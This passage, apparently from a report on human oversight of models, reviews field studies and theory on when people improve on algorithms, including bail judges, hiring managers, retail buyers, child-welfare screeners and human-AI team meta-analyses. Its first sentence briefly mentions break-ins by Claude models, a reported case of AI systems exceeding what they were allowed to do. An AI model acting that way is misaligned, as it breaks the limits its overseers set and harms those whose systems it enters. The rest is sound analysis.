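Having the facts isn't always enough to judge a situation correctly, as the Claude models' break-ins and the accident at Three Mile Island both showed. This judgement seems to be hard for both people and machines, and none of the comparisons in this section measured which are better at it. The participants were mostly students looking at pictures and members of the public playing games. None of the comparisons tested an experienced nurse or fire captain against a current model on an unfamiliar case from their own work.

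For now, the sense that a case is unusual is a weak reason to prefer a person's answer to a model's. A much stronger reason is that the person has information the model lacks. A nurse may not be able to name the cue behind a hunch, but she can say whether she has looked at the baby when the model has had only the chart.

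## What happens when people overrule a model

A nurse who has looked at a baby has a good reason to overrule a model that has only the baby's chart, but people also overrule models for much weaker reasons. Field studies of judges, recruiters, shop buyers and social workers show how often they were right to overrule a model. Much older research compares people with simple formulas.

### People against formulas

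In the studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954, the formulas usually did better than the clinicians, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, William Grove and others reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of them (46%), people did better in 8 (6%), and there was no difference in the other 65 (48%).

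These studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone. They don't show what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and changes it only in some cases, but they help explain why such changes often go wrong.

One cause is that people often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the test's 11 scales. The formulas almost always did better on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas included the clinicians' mistakes as well as their knowledge, so the advantage came from applying the same rule every time.

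People also give facts the wrong weight. Meehl thought clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. Kahneman and Klein add that statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, which gives formulas a large advantage when outcomes are hard to predict.

Poor weighting can also make people see more broken-leg cases than there are. Every case has details that the formula leaves out, and a vivid one can easily feel decisive, but very few settle the matter as a broken leg does. If a decisive fact turns up in one case in 100, someone who also sees a false exception in one case in ten will have about ten bad reasons to override for every good one. They may not notice, because after an override they often can't see what would have happened without it.

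### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

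It is hard to tell which of these overrides were right. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court finds out whether that person misbehaves, but when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what the person would have done. Even with 37,855 cases, the comparison between judges and the algorithm depends on what is assumed about the detained defendants. If all of them would have behaved well, 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but if all of them would have misbehaved, none did worse.

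Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges roughly at random. Judges on similar shifts therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. For example, judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain risk score might see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see it in 14%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone would give 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

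They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrules the algorithm only to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. A difference appears only if the judge and the algorithm disagree about who is risky.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify them with confidence.

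The better judges overruled the algorithm at least as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

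Angelova and colleagues also ran a test like Goldberg's. They built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than this model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, so whatever they added was mostly noise. The better judges beat it, which suggests they were adding something useful.

The study also provides some evidence that people see false exceptions. Judges sometimes heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Judges could learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, but afterwards the weaker judges were much more likely to detain people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk. Misconduct rates did not detectably change.

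### Hiring managers

Employers have the same problem with missing outcomes, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and workers hired after that stayed about 25% longer.

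Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a better-rated applicant was not hired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, but some made many more than others. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

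This was not an experiment. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. The result was similar in groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where managers were less likely to run out of willing green applicants.

They could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because firms sometimes hired a rejected applicant in a later month. Green applicants whom managers had passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that difference could easily be chance.

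In the six firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, though they may have wanted something other than long service, such as faster work. They also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

### Buyers of car parts

A company can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by honouring overrides in some places and ignoring them in others. An American car-parts retailer did this for Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's 2020 study, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. An algorithm flagged poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its suggestions. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers in some randomly chosen stores and the algorithm in others. The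 trial covered more than 30,000 products.

Stores that followed the buyers instead of the model made 5.77% less profit. On new products, the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But most products were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gain.

A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and get parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early on which parts are in demand. Buyers hear about this from suppliers. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned of the buyers' conversations with suppliers through interviews and didn't test their effect separately, but these conversations are a plausible reason why the buyers had an advantage only on new products.

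This is the clearest case in these studies of people doing better than a model where it has little relevant data. The buyers probably succeeded because they could ask someone who already knew how a part was selling, not because they had a special talent for judging unfamiliar products.

### Separating information from noise

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment, at a spare-parts chain, that had a better overall result. Buyers could change the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm worked without the buyers.

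The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele shows how an adjustment can add both information and noise. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in the algorithm's forecast and $\eta$ is the buyer's change to it, the variance of the error afterwards is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ is the noise that buyers add by changing forecasts at all. The last term is negative if they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high, which requires information the algorithm lacks. In the experiment, the buyers added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. Their changes improved the forecasts overall, but noise cancelled more than half of the benefit of their information. Someone with real but weaker information could easily have made the forecasts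 worse.

The table shows the average squared error of the forecasts, adjusted for the number of stores. "High-profit" products are the half that earned the most in the year before the experiment.

| Products | Algorithm alone | After buyers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-profit | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-profit | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The buyers greatly improved forecasts for new products but made almost no difference overall to forecasts for established ones. They also improved forecasts for high-profit products. Error increased for low-profit products, which could be chance, but the buyers' changes appear to have slightly reduced profit in three of the lower-earning tenths of the product range. The top fifth of products accounted for 97% of the net gain.

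Among established products, the buyers changed low-profit forecasts almost as often as high-profit ones (about 79% and 82%). They may have taken more care with the high-profit products, so the company might have kept nearly all of the benefit by asking them to review only those.

The two experiments gave buyers different powers, so their results don't contradict each other. In the earlier one, buyers could veto the algorithm's decision to drop a part. In the later one, they changed one of the algorithm's inputs, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold. This may have limited the damage from a poor judgement, but nobody tested the two arrangements side by side.

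### Child-welfare calls with faulty scores

A fault in a computer system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of whether people notice when a model is wrong. Workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, using public records on the family. Some of the highest-scoring cases carried a label requiring the worker to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. For a time, the system wrongly entered zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the scores, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

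In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. When the screen showed a mid-range score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

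The recalculated score is only the tool's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. Investigators' findings from their visits to the families are better evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Some outcomes are missing here too, because the county didn't visit families whose calls it had screened out.

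The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records, so they often had better information than the tool and didn't need to sense that something was wrong with the software. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start after such a tool is in use may not become as good at reading the records.

People don't always compensate when a tool changes. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes an immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to overrule its recommendations to detain people, and supervisors then overturned more of the officers' decisions to release.

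### What separates good overrides from bad ones

In all the field studies where people improved on a model, they seem to have had relevant facts that it lacked. The buyers had talked to suppliers and the hotline workers had heard the call. But having extra facts isn't enough. All the bail judges received reports with details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges or a note that the defendant was homeless, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. An override helps only if the extra fact bears on the outcome and the person gives it roughly the right weight.

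Feedback should help people learn which facts deserve that weight, but these studies give only indirect evidence that it does. The hiring managers had little feedback and did badly. The judges who beat the algorithm had no more years of experience than the rest, so experience alone was evidently not enough to teach the others.

The value of overrides depends on whether people choose cases in which they know something useful, not just on how many they make. Hiring managers who made more exceptions got worse results, but good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often. A company therefore can't tell well-informed employees from careless ones just by counting their overrides.

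People also overrule models because they have different goals. A hotline worker may agree that a family is at high risk but know that another team has just visited. The worker disagrees about what to do, not about the risk, so it would be wrong to count the override as a bad prediction. Other goals serve the decision-maker instead of the organisation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have had more to do with public scrutiny than with better judgement.

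A recommendation can also change decisions by changing who takes the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive explicit recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks they may make some decisions less risky for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

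### Newer field studies

Recent studies are more favourable to human judgement than older ones, but they mostly support the same explanation. Lending is one example. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein used personal loans as a case in which formulas should replace people, because defaults are rare and hard to predict. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied small-business loans, where officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they had collected more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, such as an impression of the owner. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

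ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another lending experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This suggests that some people overrule a model too rarely, whereas most of the bail judges would have done better to follow theirs.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly varied whether a manager or an algorithm alone assigned cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. With the algorithm, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers may have known things about their staff that the algorithm didn't, such as who was good at which kind of case.

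Most of the models in these studies were much simpler than the AI systems of late 2026. The bail algorithm added up points for a short list of facts and did not use the rest of the report in front of the judge. A current language model could read the whole report, so it would have some of the information that counted as private in that study.

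## The conditions under which a person and a model do better together

The buyers of car parts improved an algorithm's sales forecasts, but most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. How much a person can add to a model depends on how often the person is right when the model is wrong, and on whether anyone can identify those cases.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the opportunity, which is the share of cases in which the person is right and the model is wrong, and the risk, which is the share in which the model is right and the person is wrong. Their experiment on checking the work of AI systems used the most common answer among three people as the person's answer. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. The person and the model were both right in 49.8% of cases and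 both wrong in 22.0%.

The model alone was therefore right 65.3% of the time (49.8 + 15.5), and the people 62.5% (49.8 + 12.7). Someone who always picked the right answer when either the model or the people had it would be right 78.0% of the time, 15.5 points better than the people and 12.7 points better than the model. The gain over the better source is always the smaller of the two, because it equals the share of cases that only the weaker source got right.

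The person or the model, but not both, was right in 28.2% of the cases. Choosing between their answers by coin toss in those cases would give an overall accuracy of 63.9%, which is worse than using the model alone. To beat the model, the chooser has to pick the right answer in more than 55% of those cases (15.5 of the 28.2 percentage points). Picking it in 70% of them would give an overall accuracy of 69.5%.

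A person also can't improve on a model's accuracy by more than the model's error rate. If a model is wrong in two cases out of 100, even an ideal partner can raise accuracy by only two percentage points, and a person who wrongly overrules it in three cases will make the results worse even if they correct both of its errors.

### Settling disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what has to happen in the disagreements. In their set-up, a person answers a yes-or-no question alone, sees the model's answer, and then makes a final decision. Suppose the final decision always respects agreement, so that when the person and the model give the same answer, that answer stands. The team's results can then differ from the model's only where the person disagreed with the model and the final decision followed the person.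 Each time the person was right, the team gains a case on the model, and each time the model was right, it loses one. The same reasoning applies to disagreements settled for the model:

$$\text{team} - \text{model} = P(\text{person followed, person right}) - P(\text{person followed, model right})$$

$$\text{team} - \text{person} = P(\text{model followed, model right}) - P(\text{model followed, person right})$$

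Complementarity requires the team to be more accurate than both the model and the person. The team is more accurate than the model exactly when human correction holds, meaning that when the final decision follows the person against the model, the model is wrong more often than right. The team is more accurate than the person when algorithmic correction holds, meaning that when the final decision follows the model against the person, the person is wrong more often than right. If the model is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the model also beats the person.

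This is close to bookkeeping, so it requires no assumptions about how people think or how the model works.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own answer before seeing the model's. The last two columns of the table show how often the doctor's final decision was right and how often it was wrong when the doctor's first answer and the model's disagreed.

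| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | Team | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to model's: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
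| Spine X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Bowel lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

When radiologists reading the knee scans disagreed with the model, they usually kept their own answer. In those cases they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so their corrections did not improve on the model's answers. They chose well the few times they switched, so radiologists working with the model scored slightly higher (0.77) than radiologists alone (0.76). They would have scored 0.80 by adopting the model's answer every time.

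Both conditions held for the bowel lesions. When the endoscopists kept their own answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times; when they switched, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. The team scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the model alone.

However, the endoscopists dropped an answer they shared with the model 418 times, and were right to do so in 245 of those cases. Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version of the theorem for teams that sometimes drop shared answers. It requires the margin of right over wrong decisions, for each kind of correction, to be larger than the net loss from dropping shared answers. With the spine X-rays, doctors lost a net six cases by dropping shared answers, but their margins were 36 and 33, so the team still did nine points better than the doctors alone.

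### The dominance trap

The team beat the model in the three studies where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the model, and failed to beat it in the four where the model was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that when a model is clearly better, people rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

Their own counts indicate instead that the failures came mostly from doctors keeping wrong answers. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time in the four failures, compared with 77% for the bowel lesions and 81% for the spine X-rays. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time in the failures and 64% to 90% of the time in the successes.

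A better model can produce this result even if people stay just as vigilant. As the model improves, the person is the one who is wrong in more of their disagreements. Someone who keeps their own answer as often as before will then be wrong more often than right when they do so, and has to be more selective to pass the test.

Seven studies are too few to establish which explanation is correct. In all of them, the doctors committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Over-reliance may be more common when people see the model's answer straight away. The AI was also simulated in all four failures, but real in two of the three successes.

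A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even on tasks where the model is better than people. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a study in which Felipe Yáñez and colleagues found this by statistically combining people's and models' judgements, giving more weight to confident ones.

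### Why knowing how good each one is doesn't settle whom to follow

Average accuracy shows little about which cases people and a model each get right. If people are right 62.5% of the time and a model is right 65.3% of the time, they might succeed on almost the same cases, and choosing between their answers could then add nothing to the model's accuracy. But the people might also be right every time the model is wrong, in which case always choosing the correct answer would give 100% accuracy.

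Following whichever of the two is surer in each case can produce worse decisions than either would make alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this of any fixed rule that turns the person's and the model's probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule always follows the same party or switches only when the other is completely certain.

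The following example, based on the method of their proof, has 64 patients.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ill | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% |
| 27 | Ill | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 30 patients a 90% chance of illness, and 27 of them are ill. If any probability over 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, each alone makes five mistakes. Following whichever is more confident produces six, because it misdiagnoses all six healthy patients. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same six mistakes.

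The doctor's 90% is accurate for those 30 patients as a group, but not for the three on whom the model disagrees, who are all healthy. Calibration describes the doctor's and the model's records separately, but choosing between them requires knowing the outcomes for each combination of their estimates. Someone who had seen enough past cases would notice that the patient is always healthy when one estimate is 90% and the other is 40%, and would make no mistakes.

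The exception for certainty also works in this example, where mistakes fall to three if the doctor decides every case except those in which the model is certain. Meehl's broken leg fits this exception because the observer who steps in has practically no doubt. Being 95% sure isn't enough, since that figure may not hold when the other party disagrees. People who say they are certain are also sometimes wrong, so even this exception is less reliable in practice than in the theorem.

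The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that following the surer party usually does harm. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to get a guarantee. The first requires independent errors. For example, three people who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will be right 78% of the time by majority vote. But nobody can assume that a person and a model make independent errors. The second is to collect data on how the person and the model did on the same cases and learn from it which one to follow. This is hardest for unfamiliar situations, because there are few past cases to learn from.

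### Different mistakes

Two parties who tend to fail on the same cases have little to offer each other. If each is right with probability $a$, and the correlation between their errors is $\phi$, then

$$\text{opportunity} = (1-\phi)\, a\,(1-a)$$

If two parties are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the opportunity (the share of cases in which the first is wrong and the second is right) is about 23%. It falls to 13% at a correlation of 0.41, which Shi and colleagues found between people and a model, and to 9% at 0.60, which they found between two models from different companies. In their tests, adding a person's answer to a model's was therefore more useful than adding a second model's answer.

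In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They estimated that the correlation between judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a network, but about 0.7 for two people or two networks.

They then used a statistical program to combine the judgements of each pair. A person paired with a network could beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even if one partner was somewhat less accurate than the other. The partners' accuracy had to be fairly similar, though, because a much weaker partner's errors outweigh the benefit of its being different. Using both partners' confidence ratings also helped, raising the mixed pairs' accuracy on the most distorted pictures from 64% to 72%.

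Those networks learned from labelled photographs, but language models learn from people's writing, so they might share more of people's mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with GPT-5's. The correlation between the errors in the two sets of forecasts was 0.22 for the results of social-science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events.

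The second figure probably exaggerates how alike their reasoning was. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount whichever way it lands, even if they reasoned differently. Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Telling it to take a contrarian view lowered the correlations from 0.96 to 0.50 and from 0.22 to −0.34, but none of their other instructions made a correlation negative.

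Correlated errors do more harm when people don't know how good the model is. Someone who knew exactly how its estimates related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Someone who doesn't know this needs a margin of safety. For numerical estimates, Byun and Wilder prove that using the model is sure to help only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's estimates}}$$

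Here $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the model's, and $\delta$ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's estimates and the truth. If errors make up a fifth of the variance in the person's estimates, $\delta$ must be more than five times $\gamma$. A good forecaster therefore has less reason than a poor one to use a model of unknown quality. A model's quality is least certain on kinds of task that nobody has tested it on.

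### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating a model's agreement as new evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in patients who have it. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A model examines the same X-ray and reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If the doctor counts the model's report as separate evidence, the odds rise to 16:1, or 94%, although the report added no new evidence.

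This mistake is called correlation neglect. Here it makes the doctor too confident but does little harm, because 80% and 94% both point to pneumonia. With other evidence, it can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a blood test has also given a result that is six times as common in patients without pneumonia. The correct odds are then 4:6, or 40%, and the doctor should lean against pneumonia. Counting the shadow twice gives odds of 16:6, or 73%, so the doctor would lean towards it instead.

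Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the effect of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for combining it badly with what the person already knows. Someone who combined evidence perfectly would incur no penalty, so seeing the model's answer could never make their decisions worse on average.

The new information a model provides can also be more useful to a team than the model is alone. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a doctor will treat it only if its probability is above 40%. If the doctor and the model each have independent evidence that multiplies the odds of disease by 10, either piece of evidence alone raises the probability to only about 9%, which is too low for treatment. Both together raise it to about 50%, so the doctor would treat the patient.

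*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a stronger AI can make a team worse. For example, a person with ten equally strong cues might be right 76% of the time alone. If a weak AI has only one of those cues and the person ignores the overlap, that cue counts double, and by the paper's formula accuracy falls to 75.2%. With a stronger AI that has three of the ten cues, the same mistake makes three cues count double. This distorts the balance of the evidence further, and accuracy falls to 74.8%.

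A stronger AI usually also has some cues that the person lacks, and with enough of them the team's performance recovers. The table shows how much evidence the AI needs, relative to the person's, if the person trusts it fully and ignores the overlap in their evidence.

| Share of the AI's cues that the person already has | Team beats the person if the AI has | AI alone beats the team if it has |
|---|---|---|
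| 50% | any evidence at all | over 162% as much evidence as the person |
| 90% | over 80% as much | over 107% as much |

With a 90% overlap, complementarity is possible only if the person and the AI are almost equally well informed. If the AI is weaker than that, the team does worse than the person alone but still better than the AI alone. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a WebWire press release about the study, therefore overstates the theorem when it claims that such a team does worse than either member alone.

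Some distrust can protect people from this mistake. A person who gives the AI half the proper weight is worse off with a weak AI only if the overlap is above 75%, compared with 50% for a person who trusts it fully. But they also make less use of a strong AI's new information.

Kong and colleagues also applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment published by other researchers in 2025, and found more distrust than double-counting. They analysed 315 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too low for double-counting to do much harm. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, compared with 85% for the people it helped,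 so the main problem was that they didn't rely on it enough.

A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports finding that people fail to allow for the correlation between their own information and an AI's. This correlation neglect could matter more when a doctor and a model look at the same scan. But in the formula's worst case, where the AI has only cues the person already has, the loss is only about one percentage point, so double-counting probably explains just a small part of why teams disappoint.

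### What a good record is evidence of

A person and a model show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Researchers can calculate this only after the event, and Ferrario and colleagues argue that it is more useful as evidence of reliability than as a score. A patient whose endoscopist used an AI tool can't check the diagnosis, but can reasonably accept it if it came from a reliable process, meaning that this kind of doctor, using this tool in this way, usually gets such cases right. If such teams have done better in the past than either the doctors or the tool alone, that is one reason to think the process is reliable.

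A decision process can be reliable without complementarity, which means that the person and the model do better together than either does alone. If a model never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always gave the model's answer would be following a perfectly reliable process. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability, since two poor judges can do better together and still be poor. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of patients.

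Ferrario and colleagues consider the evidence strong when the gain is large enough to matter in practice, lasts through software updates and changes in the cases, and doesn't depend on exhausting effort. By this standard, the gain of about three points with the bowel lesions is decent evidence for the tool those 21 endoscopists used and the way they used it. A hospital that installed a new version, or showed doctors the model's answer first, would need to test the team again.

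Even a long record may be weak evidence of how well a team handles unfamiliar cases, because most of its cases are ordinary. The endoscopists saw 504 video clips. If one lesion in 100 were of a kind that neither they nor the model had learned to recognise, about five clips would show one, far too few to tell whether the team handles such lesions well.

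## What AI advice does to people's ability to catch its errors

People can only correct a model's error if they notice it, and seeing the model's answer may make that harder. There is now fairly good evidence that people who would have got a case right alone can get it wrong after reading a confident wrong answer, at least when they aren't experts in the task. Months of working with AI might also make people worse at doing the job without it, but the evidence for this is mixed.

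### A hundred experiments on teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g$ = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g$ = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' $g$ is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers usually call a $g$ of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

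Teams did worse than their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options ($g$ = −0.27, about 85% of the comparisons), but did better than that member when creating something, such as a text or an image ($g$ = 0.19, about 10%). The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person had to choose between them.

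Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams did better than either member alone when the people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% alone.

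Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may simply be that people are right less often when they disagree with a better AI, as was the case for the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies.

Across the 370 comparisons, AI explanations and confidence statements made no significant difference, although many researchers had hoped they would help people catch more errors.

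### Whether people had a chance to learn

An explanation can help people judge an AI's answer if they know which explanations tend to go with wrong answers, but they have to learn this from cases where they find out the outcome. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave people no chance to learn this way. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told people the right answers. Only ten papers included any set-up with feedback on outcomes, and none compared the same task with and without that feedback.

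| Set-up | Comparisons | Team against the better member ($g$) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| All set-ups with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All set-ups without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |

Explanations were associated with better teamwork only when people also got feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the institute behind the re-analysis, calls the earlier verdict on teams "overly pessimistic" in its press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. That claim is too strong, because the margin of error for explanations with feedback includes zero gain and the 24 comparisons come from at most ten papers. Studies that gave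 feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time.

The idea is still plausible, because it matches Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a hunch. A person who never learns the right answers can't find out when the AI tends to be wrong. The average result for teams is therefore weak evidence about someone such as a doctor who has used one tool for a year and knows how the patients fared.

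### Help that passes on the model's errors

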